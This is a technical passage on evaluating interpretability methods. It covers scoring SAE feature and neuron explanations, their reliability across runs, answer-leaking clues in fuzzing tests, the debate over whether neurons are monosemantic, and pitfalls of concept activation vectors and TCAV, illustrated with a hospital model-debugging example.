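Here $W$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average from its tokens, and $B$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. $S$ is the share of the variation in activations that lies between texts, and $\hat S$ is the same share for the predictions. Any prediction that is constant within each text scores at most $\sqrt{S}$, which is 0.23 in the example.

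On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, Chen found that this limit averaged 0.288, higher than the 0.160 that GPT-4's published simulations scored. The release lists the five top texts first, and predicting activity on only those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it can't have used this rule. But the comparison shows that a pooled score of 0.160 doesn't prove that the simulator can pick out the right tokens.

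The formula can also explain why one scorer beats another. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the same neurons. It led GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that lead came from the differences between texts. GPT-4 did at least as well as Jev when Chen used rank correlation instead.

### How much scores change between runs

A good score on one run would mean little if the same feature got a poor score on the next. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

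- the corpus, which was the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or code from GitHub
- the random draw of activating examples from the same corpus
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, which they paraphrased

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the reliability ratio from measurement theory applied to differences between features. They counted values below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

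| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and purity both had reliability close to zero across random draws. Reliability is a share of variance, so its true value can't be negative, but the estimate can fall slightly below zero when there is no sign of lasting differences between features. The low reliability fits an earlier finding by Li, Jin and colleagues that a readability score based on guessing activations was not repeatable enough.

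The researchers rate detection the most stable test overall because its results held up well under a new explainer or a new wording, though its stability across draws was poor. Fuzzing was more stable than detection across draws, but its stability was poor in every row. Its results changed even when the label was reworded without changing its meaning, and the researchers advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

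The corpus results are harder to interpret because a feature that activates on web pages and not on code may be specialized. But scores also shifted between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so specialization probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

The ICC also depends on how much the features' true scores differ. If they were all nearly the same, even small random errors would give a low ICC. A low ICC therefore means that a test can't rank these features reliably, though the error in any one score could still be small.

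#### Comparing kinds of autoencoder

Papers often use these scores to argue that one SAE design produces more interpretable features than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and found that the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design did, on every test and in both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

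An engineer choosing an SAE therefore shouldn't give much weight to a published difference based on one corpus and one draw. The percentages are approximate because the study covered one layer per model, used only Gemini Flash as the scorer, and had between 100 and 267 features in each condition. The study measured reliability but not validity.

### Why unstable rankings matter for debugging

Average scores don't show most of this instability. On Pythia, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora, yet the top-ranked features changed. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from one random draw with the ten highest from another. For simulation, detection and purity, the overlap was close to chance or lower. By chance, two lists of ten features picked from the same 250 would share 0.4 features on average.

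This affects anyone who uses the scores to decide which features to work on. The hospital's engineer might sort the features by detection score and inspect the top ten. If a colleague repeated this with a fresh draw of texts, he would probably inspect ten different features and might form a different theory about the false alarms. Either list could leave out the feature that causes the false alarms just because its label was tested on an unlucky set of texts.

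The top scores are also likely to fall on a retest. If $m$ is the average score of all features, $s$ is the score of the selected feature and the ICC is $\rho$, a standard estimate for its score on a new draw is

$$m + \rho(s - m).$$

With an average of 0.67 and Pythia's ICC of 0.18, a feature that scored 0.90 would be expected to score about 0.71 next time.

Averaging over several draws helps if a single draw has some reliability. If that reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ draws has a reliability of $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. To reach 0.75, detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. Averaging may not help simulation, where the reliability estimates are around zero.

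Choosing features for their connection to the failure works better for debugging. The engineer can list the features that are active on the falsely urgent messages and test which ones affect the urgency score. That leaves perhaps ten labels to check, few enough that she can test each on several hundred texts.

### Test items that give away the answer

The chance levels in the first table are valid only if a scorer can't do well without using the label. Chen found that this is often false for fuzzing.

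He examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The activating texts are 17 tokens long, and the website's software cuts them so that the strongest activation is in the middle. The peak is on the ninth token in 91.3% of them, so that token almost always has a mark. In the non-activating texts, the software places the marks with a random number generator that starts from the same seed every time, so they keep landing in the same places, which almost never include the middle.

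A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, ignoring the label and the words, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored these runs.

A rule that used only the number of marks worked almost as well, scoring 0.969. The non-activating texts had an average of 3.6 marks, and the activating ones had 1.9. The counts differ because the software bases the number of marks in non-activating texts on the average number of active tokens, but in activating texts it marks only the tokens with at least 30% of the maximum activation.

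#### How certain the result is

The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code and had to infer which version of the code the website used. If the marks in the non-activating texts were in random places instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880, still above 0.838. But it would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance. The counting result doesn't depend on where those marks were.

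Chen didn't show that the language models used either clue. He looked for items where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers rejected all five of the non-activating texts with a mark in the middle and accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts without one. So they rarely followed the rule, though 16 items is a very small sample. Scorers tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked better. They may have used the count, or some features may be easier to recognize.

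A score of 0.838 on these items is weak evidence for a label, because a rule that ignores the label can score higher. The rankings of features could still be sound. Chen tested this with Jev's simulation scores for 49 features, first on the stored texts and then on texts without the position clue. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The clue may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of texts also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive texts.

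The risk is greater if someone trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts with labels, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without labels scored 0.438, so it reached most of the first score without them.

#### Clues in other pipelines

Delphi, the open-source program from EleutherAI that many researchers use for these tests, no longer centres the peak by default. But Chen found that it always marks the same position in the non-activating texts, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. Delphi also tested each feature on 50 texts, ten of which it had already shown to the explainer. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for autoencoders, shows its texts without marks, so it can't contain this kind of clue.

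### Baselines to report with a score

Chen proposes two baselines, both measured on the same texts as the original score. The first is the scorer's score when the explanations are shuffled, so that each feature gets one written for a different feature. The second is the best score from a list of rules, drawn up in advance, that ignore the explanations, such as "yes if the middle token has a mark". The original score counts as evidence for the explanations only if it beats the best rule and drops to that rule's level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

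A scorer can pass this check. Chen cut 64-token texts from ordinary web pages so that the peak could fall anywhere in the text. Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 over 49 features with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of the 0.331, came from finding the right tokens within a text. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model than the usual scorers, also scored far higher with real labels (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019).

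It is better still to remove the clues from the test. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D),$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the marks in activating and non-activating texts. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups and 1 if no pattern appears in both. To bring $D$ to 0, the engineer can copy the marks for each non-activating text from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. The rule then does no better than chance. Chen derived this method but has not tried it.

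Shuffled labels are a weak baseline, because a label from another feature is usually about something unrelated. If the feature detects doses, "health" will score much higher than "French cities" on almost any test. It therefore helps to score a few plausible alternatives too, such as "health", "numbers with units" and "names of medicines". Telling these apart takes more texts than most pipelines use. When Chen split sets of about ten or 25 texts per feature in half, the two halves gave different best labels for roughly a quarter to a third of the features.

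A more basic mistake is to leave out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored texts, the typical correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it. Language models give extreme internal values to whatever comes first, so without the special token, the first word produces misleadingly strong activations in the autoencoder. An engineer who makes this mistake may reject a good label because the activations are wrong.

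#### Networks with random weights

Good scores don't show that the features come from anything the model learned. Chen cites work in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also did well on these tests. One possible reason is that text already has the kind of structure that an autoencoder extracts, and a random network preserves much of it. For example, even an untrained network gives the word "dose" its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder trained on that network could learn a "dose" feature.

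The label "dose" would be correct for such a feature, so a high score would be valid evidence for the input claim. But a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found what the model learned to compute. To support that conclusion, researchers would need to train an autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights and show that the real model's features do better in some way. An engineer with one suspicious feature can skip this comparison and test whether the feature affects the output.

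### Testing a feature without a label

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. To separate the two, Paulo and Belrose removed the label from the test. In their main method, intruder detection, a person or a language model reads five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and tries to pick the one that does not. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

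The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and found the intruder 64% of the time. For the texts with the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. About a third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs, and tended to be lower. A language model therefore seems a reasonable substitute for people in this task, although the only people in the comparison were the two researchers who designed the test.

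They also tried a method that needs less compute. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the method measures whether the lists for activating texts are closer to each other than to those for other texts. Existing models did this badly, so they had to train their own.

If the engineer can spot the intruders easily but "medication doses" scores poorly, the label is probably at fault and she should have it rewritten. If she can't spot them, a new label is unlikely to help. But a high score for the feature doesn't show that any particular label is right, since "health" and "medication doses" could both fit the same four texts.

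Intruder detection also needs controls. Some random directions would probably pass this test too, given the earlier result for random directions in BERT. The marks could also be a problem, because Paulo and Belrose give every intruder the average number of marks in the activating texts, rounded down, while the number in the activating texts can vary. Chen's results suggest checking whether the intruder can be identified from the number of marks alone.

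### Do most neurons have one main job?

Researchers turned to SAE features partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly mistaken. He works at the AI startup Goodfire and started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons. He counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a pole, so a neuron that can go both positive and negative has two. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

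If this is right, engineers could often work with neurons directly and avoid the errors an autoencoder adds. But the numbers come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and he warns against relying on them too precisely. The share depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, he describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations looked unrelated until he noticed they came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this pattern because it only used earlier words.

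The 2023 project judged about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter thezvi that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% figure, because both the models and the tools differ. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL.

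#### One meaning or several

The argument depends on finding a common description for things that seem unrelated. The best-known case is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. This description can be tested, and the predictions reported in press accounts held up. The neuron also responds to the corners of pool tables and to V-shaped flames, while round shapes reduce its activation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a later revision of the essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

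It is harder to judge whether some other neurons have one meaning or several. One language-model neuron started out detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one function with offshoots. An engineer who tested the label "iy" would find it misses many activating texts, and suppressing the neuron would affect all three uses. For debugging, it doesn't much matter whether the neuron has one meaning or three, as long as the label covers all three uses.

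Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks it defines "one meaning" too loosely and that several of the examples still have more than one, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He also doubts that labelling neurons can guarantee a complete picture, since neurons with harmless labels may do something harmful in combination. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Both comments come from an MIT Technology Review article summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026). Hilton's figure and the 90% probably don't conflict, because it's possible to know what activates most neurons without knowing how the model works.

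#### Later evidence

In November, Goodfire released *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Its tests of neuron descriptions include detection and simulation, and it compares neurons with random directions. The BERT result shows why that comparison is important, because 90% would mean little if auditors found one main job in nearly as many random directions.

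The sparsity reported in one model does not hold to the same degree in some others. The test keeps only the most active neurons for each token and sets the rest to zero. In the first model, keeping about 7.8% of the neurons in the parts tested increased the prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the original figures all come from that model, and repeats the test on 23 others. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons to keep the increase in error within the same limit, and the largest needed 21.5%. The largest also needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so someone tracing one of its predictions would have far more labels to check.

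Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports part of Cammarata's view, but it doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. One neuron they found in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John, so an engineer who trusted the description wouldn't know what the neuron contributes.

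Even if 90% of neurons do have one main function, an engineer still has to check each neuron she plans to change, because the chance that 20 randomly chosen neurons all have one main function is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

### Settings and controls

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. They also suggest repeating the whole evaluation with fresh draws before interpreting it. They treat an ICC below 0.5 as a warning, as well as an overlap between top features of less than twice the chance level. The table adds Chen's controls and the others described above.

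| Setting or control | What to do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Include texts from the model's actual work, and score them separately | Labels that fit only one kind of text |
| Sampling | Record how many top-activating and random texts the test uses, and include weaker activations | Scores that hold only for the strongest examples |
| Near misses | Add inactive texts on closely related subjects | Labels that are too broad |
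| Separate texts | Keep the explainer's texts out of the test | Labels that fit only the examples behind them |
| Beginning-of-text token | Use it in the same way as during the autoencoder's training | False activations on the first word |
| Position and marks | Cut texts at random points, and give both groups the same patterns of marks | Clues to the answer |
| Models and prompts | Record the version of the explainer and scorer, and the exact prompts | Differences that come from the pipeline |
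| Repeated draws | Report the ICC and the overlap between top features | Rankings that depend on luck |
| Shuffled labels | Score every feature with another feature's label | Scores that don't depend on the label |
| Explanation-free rule | Report the best rule on the same texts | Tests that a scorer can pass without the label |
| Rival labels | Score several plausible alternatives on the same texts | A wrong label that is close enough to pass |
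| Random comparison | For claims about a whole method, repeat the test with random directions or a network with random weights | Patterns that don't depend on training |

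## Checking concept directions learned from examples

The hospital's image network may have no single unit that detects rulers, because networks often spread a concept over many neurons. The engineer can instead look for a direction in the network's activations by building a concept activation vector (CAV) from photographs with and without rulers. She names the concept before she finds the direction, so she needs to check that the direction represents that concept. She can then use testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to estimate whether moving along the direction raises the melanoma score.

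### From examples to a score

A CAV comes from a linear classifier that separates positive examples, which show the concept, from negative ones, usually random images. The classifier predicts "ruler" when $v \cdot h + b > 0$, where $h$ is the list of activations in one layer, $v$ is the CAV and $b$ is an offset. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs and TCAV together. As Nicolson and colleagues describe it, TCAV takes each image of a class, measures how fast the class score changes as the activations move along $v$, and counts the images for which the change is positive.

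If $h(x)$ holds the activations for image $x$, and $g_k$ computes the score for class $k$ from them, this rate of change is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{g_k(h(x)+\epsilon v) - g_k(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score is the number of images of class $k$ with $S_k(x) > 0$, divided by the number of images of class $k$.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the ruler CAV is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the network computes the melanoma score as $g = 3h_1 - h_2^2$. The gradient is $(3, -2h_2)$, so $S = 2.4 - 1.2h_2$. For five melanoma photographs this gives:

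| Photograph | $h_2$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −1.20 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph 4 counts as much as photograph 1, although the model's score is 15 times as sensitive to the concept in photograph 1. A high TCAV score therefore means that the concept's effect is usually positive, but the effect may be tiny.

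The method also needs a non-linear step somewhere after the chosen layer. Without one, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single CAV always scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude layers that have no non-linear step after them.

### The significance test

A classifier trained to separate two sets of random images also produces a direction, and that direction has a TCAV score too. The ruler score means something only if it differs from scores like these. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same positive examples and a different random set of negatives. They trained random CAVs on pairs of random sets, then compared the two groups of TCAV scores with Welch's t-test:

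$$t = \frac{\bar{T}_C - \bar{T}_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is a group's mean score, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of CAVs in it. They called a concept significant if $p < 0.01$. The random CAVs' mean score, which they call the null, is often close to 0.5. A significant score above it suggests that the concept raises the class score, and one below it that the concept lowers the class score.

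Suppose 30 ruler CAVs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 30 random ones average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then $t = 6.1$, well above the threshold of about 2.7 needed here. But the result depends on how many CAVs the engineer trains. With the same standard deviations, a ruler average of 0.55 gives $t = 1.0$ with 30 CAVs in each group and a significant $t = 3.2$ with 300. She should look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

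The test uses the same positive examples in every run, so it can't show how much the result depends on them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that CAVs from two different photograph collections can be almost unrelated. Brown and Kvinge warned in 2023 that someone could manipulate the results through the concept examples. A direction that stands for shaved skin would also pass the test as easily as one that stands for rulers, if shaved skin affects the score.

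### Accuracy on held-out examples

The easiest check is whether the classifier separates photographs of rulers from other photographs on examples it wasn't trained on. If it doesn't, calculating a TCAV score is pointless. Nicolson and colleagues used only CAVs with at least 90% accuracy on held-out images in their main experiments.

They also built CAVs for a melanoma classifier, using 70 images per concept. They labelled three possible distractions by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. Concept classifiers for these reached 80–90% accuracy. For clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks, accuracy was only 50–65% with random images as negatives and 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. A ruler CAV in such a network is therefore probably better than a CAV for a clinical sign, which may be part of the reason if "ruler" gets a more extreme TCAV score than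 "irregular streaks".

Small test sets make the accuracy uncertain. If the engineer holds out 20 photographs, half of them with rulers, and the classifier gets 14 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 0.48 to 0.85, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

High accuracy shows that the layer encodes some difference between the two sets. If the ruler photographs all came from one clinic, that difference could come from the clinic's camera rather than the rulers.

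### Stability over random negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, calculated how much a CAV varies when the engineer draws new negatives. They kept the concept examples fixed, used a logistic regression classifier, and let the number of negatives $N$ grow. Under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV, summed over its entries, shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The variance of the sensitivity $S_k(x)$ for a given image shrinks at the same rate.

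The TCAV score doesn't necessarily become more stable, because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose a second draw of negatives gives the CAV $(0.76, 0.65)$ in the example above, less than four degrees away from the first. The sensitivity for photograph 4 then changes from 0.12 to −0.19, so the TCAV score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Wenkmann and Garreau think inputs like this, which they call borderline points, explain why the variance of TCAV scores levelled off in their experiments on images, text and tables of personal data. In one layer of an image network, their fitted curve levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.04.

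Averaging over runs helps more. If each run uses separate negatives, the variance of the average falls roughly in proportion to the number of runs, so ten runs would reduce 0.04 to about 0.01. If the engineer wants a stable TCAV score, she should split her negatives over several runs of modest size. If she wants to use the direction itself, for example to remove the ruler signal from the activations, she should put more negatives into each run. In one image experiment, the variance of the CAVs rose at first and began to fall only after about 200 negatives, so the $1/N$ rule may not help much with small sets.

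A direction can be stable across runs and still mix the intended concept with another. If every ruler photograph also has a pen mark, the direction learned in each run will include the pen mark.

### Agreement across layers

An engineer usually wants to know about the whole model, but each CAV belongs to one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can have the same effect. Let $f$ compute the later layer from the earlier one. Vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if, for every input with activations $h$ in the earlier layer,

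$$f(h + v_1) = f(h) + v_2.$$

This almost never holds in a real network. For example, a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to its input raises the output by 1 if the input was 2, by 0.5 if it was −0.5, and not at all if it was −3, so no single $v_2$ matches all three. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats every time the input moves by $v_1$. In experiments on a network trained on ImageNet, "striped" CAVs from neighbouring layers were more consistent than random directions, but even a vector optimized for consistency left an error.

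As a result, TCAV scores can differ between layers for the same concept and class. Nicolson and colleagues made Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects varying in colour, shape and texture. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers in both layers were over 93% accurate. In the ImageNet network, "striped" raised the score for "tiger" in the last layer tested, but the earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

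They measure agreement by the share $q$ of layers whose TCAV score lies above the null:

$$\text{consistency} = |2q - 1|.$$

The score is 1 if all layers are on the same side and 0 if they split evenly. With four layers, three above and one below gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

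The researchers suspect that different layers represent different parts of a concept. Images they generated to match the "car" CAV showed box-like shapes for early layers and recognizable parts of cars for later ones. The engineer should therefore calculate the score in several layers and report every result. Choosing the layer with the highest score would make almost any concept look more important than it is.

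### Overlap with correlated concepts

Two concepts that often appear together can have nearly the same direction. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on versions of Elements that differed only in how "red" and "triangle" were related, then compared the two concepts' CAVs by cosine similarity. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the CAVs had a small positive similarity. When every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so the "red" CAV also represented "not blue" and "not green".

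Even the small overlap in the second network produced a misleading explanation. For the class "striped triangles", the TCAV scores were high for "striped", "triangle" and "red", although colour isn't part of the class's definition. The network recognized striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. These images don't rule out a small effect of redness on the network's score for the class, but one could check for it by changing a triangle's colour and comparing the scores.

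The same researchers' melanoma experiment shows how hard this is to notice. In the 2024 version of their paper, the TCAV scores agreed across layers. They were high for irregular clinical signs in the malignant class and often not significant for rulers and the other distractions, which the researchers took as some evidence that the network worked like a human expert. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, its opposite, possibly because both CAVs used the same negatives and so pointed away from the same images. In the 2025 journal version, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that overlapping concepts made the explanations impossible to interpret.

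#### Testing on examples that separate the concepts

Ordinary test accuracy can hide the overlap. Suppose the engineer holds out 100 photographs with rulers, 90 of which also have pen marks, and 100 without rulers, 10 of which have pen marks. A ruler classifier that detects only pen marks gets 180 of the 200 right, or 90%. The 20 it gets wrong are the photographs that have a ruler or pen marks but not both.

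Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, propose comparing a concept bottleneck model's accuracy on images where two concepts are both present or both absent with its accuracy on images where only one is present. On bird photographs, the gap was largest for pairs of concepts with correlations near 1 or −1. Another test is to remove a concept from the image and check whether the model still predicts it. In one photograph, their model still predicted two features of a bird's bill after they removed the whole head.

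They also generated scenes of simple 3D shapes to control the correlations. When a ring and a many-sided ball always appeared together in training, the model recognized the ring in new, uncorrelated scenes with 99.5% accuracy and the ball with 43.1%. It had learned the easier shape and used it to predict the other. With plenty of training data, the problem began at a correlation of about 0.9, and with less data it began at lower correlations. The problem did not show up on a standard test set with the same correlation as the training data. For other pairs, such as the cube and the sphere, the model learned neither shape properly.

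These models learn many concepts at once with a deep network, while a CAV comes from a linear classifier trained on one layer of an already trained network. But both learn from labels that a correlated concept could predict, so the comparison works for CAVs too. The engineer needs photographs that show a ruler without a pen mark, and others that show a pen mark without a ruler. If she can find some, she should also add them to the training examples, and could give them extra weight. When Heidemann and colleagues gave images with only one of two correlated concepts 14 times the weight, accuracy on the ball rose from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

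Some overlap between CAVs reflects a real relationship between the concepts. In the ImageNet network, the CAV for "field" was most similar to those for "grass" and "earth". The CAV for "sidewalk" was similar to the one for "hedge", partly because many hedge examples showed a path or road. More varied hedge examples would probably reduce the overlap between "sidewalk" and "hedge", but not the overlap of "field" with "grass" and "earth".

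### Position in the image

In a convolutional network, many layers keep a grid of activations, with $D$ numbers at each position. A CAV trained on such a layer has a separate set of weights for each position, so it can stand for "ruler at the bottom of the picture". Nicolson and colleagues check for this with the CAV's spatial norms,

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{ijd}^2},$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the position. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

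When the examples showed the concept throughout the image, the norms averaged over many CAVs were uniform across positions. Single CAVs had uneven patterns that changed with the random negative examples, so the engineer should look at the average. When the examples showed the concept only on the left, the norms were higher on the left. In the melanoma network, the CAV for "dark borders" had most of its weight at the top, and the researchers suggest collecting examples with dark borders elsewhere.

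CAVs can also test whether a model's output depends on a concept's position. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for the right often didn't differ from the null. If rulers usually lie along one edge in the hospital's photographs, the engineer can build one CAV for each edge and see whether the melanoma score depends on where the ruler is. The norms don't work for layers that have already averaged over positions, and Nicolson and colleagues say the norms can't be used to visualize position in transformers.

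### When a good separator points the wrong way

A CAV can separate the examples perfectly and still point away from the change that a ruler causes in the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations,

$$h_1 = c + d, \qquad h_2 = d,$$

where $c$ is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the brightness of the photograph, which varies widely and has nothing to do with rulers. Neither activation separates the photographs well by itself, but $h_1 - h_2 = c$ does so perfectly. The classifier therefore learns the direction $(1, -1)$. Adding a ruler to a photograph changes the activations by $(1, 0)$, which is 45 degrees away. The classifier needs the $-1$ to cancel out the brightness.

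This can give a concept a high TCAV score even when it has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the melanoma score is $-h_2$, so darker photographs score higher and rulers have no effect. The gradient is $(0, -1)$, and its dot product with the learned direction $(1, -1)$ is 1 on every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 1, the highest possible, although the gradient's dot product with the true ruler direction $(1, 0)$ is 0.

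In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based CAVs to deal with this divergence. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, these don't come from separating positive and negative examples. They are directions in activation space that best correlate with how strongly the concept is present. A simple way to find such a direction is to measure how each activation changes with the concept label:

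$$p_j = \frac{\text{cov}(h_j, c)}{\text{var}(c)}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, this equals the average of $h_j$ on photographs with a ruler minus its average on photographs without one. In the example, this gives the correct result, $(1, 0)$.

A pattern-based direction still picks up anything that accompanies the concept. If photographs with rulers were brighter by 0.5 on average, the pattern would be $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the melanoma score would appear to fall when a ruler is present. The ordinary CAV would remain $(1, -1)$. The ordinary CAV is better for detecting rulers, but the pattern is usually closer to the right direction for testing how a ruler affects the score, provided the two sets of photographs differ in little else. The engineer can calculate both, and if their TCAV scores lie on opposite sides of the null, she shouldn't rely on either. She can measure the change in the activations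 directly if she has edited pairs of photographs.

### Concept directions inside a bottleneck model

Errors in CAVs also carry over into models that use them. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model takes a trained network and uses CAVs in place of trained concept predictors, so it doesn't need concept labels for every training image. The value of concept $j$ is $u_j = v_j \cdot h$, and a final layer adds up $\theta_{jk}u_j$ over all concepts to get the score for class $k$. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested such a model on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, using three measures:

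- The global importance metric is the cosine similarity between a concept's weights $\theta_{jk}$ across the species and the annotators' values for the same concept and species.
- The existence metric takes the concepts with the largest contributions $\theta_{jk}u_j$ to a prediction and gives the share of them that are present in the photograph.
- The location metric gives the share of these concepts whose body part has its centre inside the most active region of the concept's heatmap.

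Many concepts had low global importance scores, and some scores were negative, such as −0.63 for "black eye". These scores are weaker evidence against the model than they appear, because the model uses the weights only to tell species apart. If most species have black eyes, a weight near or below zero could be reasonable.

The existence results are more worrying. When the model named the species correctly, its most important concept was present in the photograph only 55.4% of the time. For the top five concepts the figure was 45.8%. For one American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat". When the researchers ranked concepts by their values $u_j$ alone, the top one was present 85.4% of the time, so the directions themselves often identified concepts that were in the photograph.

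Part of the gap may come from how the metric treats absent concepts. If "white throat" has a value of −2 and a weight of −1.5, it adds +3 to the score, which means the lack of a white throat supports the prediction. The metric counts this as an error. An explanation that showed only "white throat" would still mislead the reader, so a tool built on such a model should show the sign of each value.

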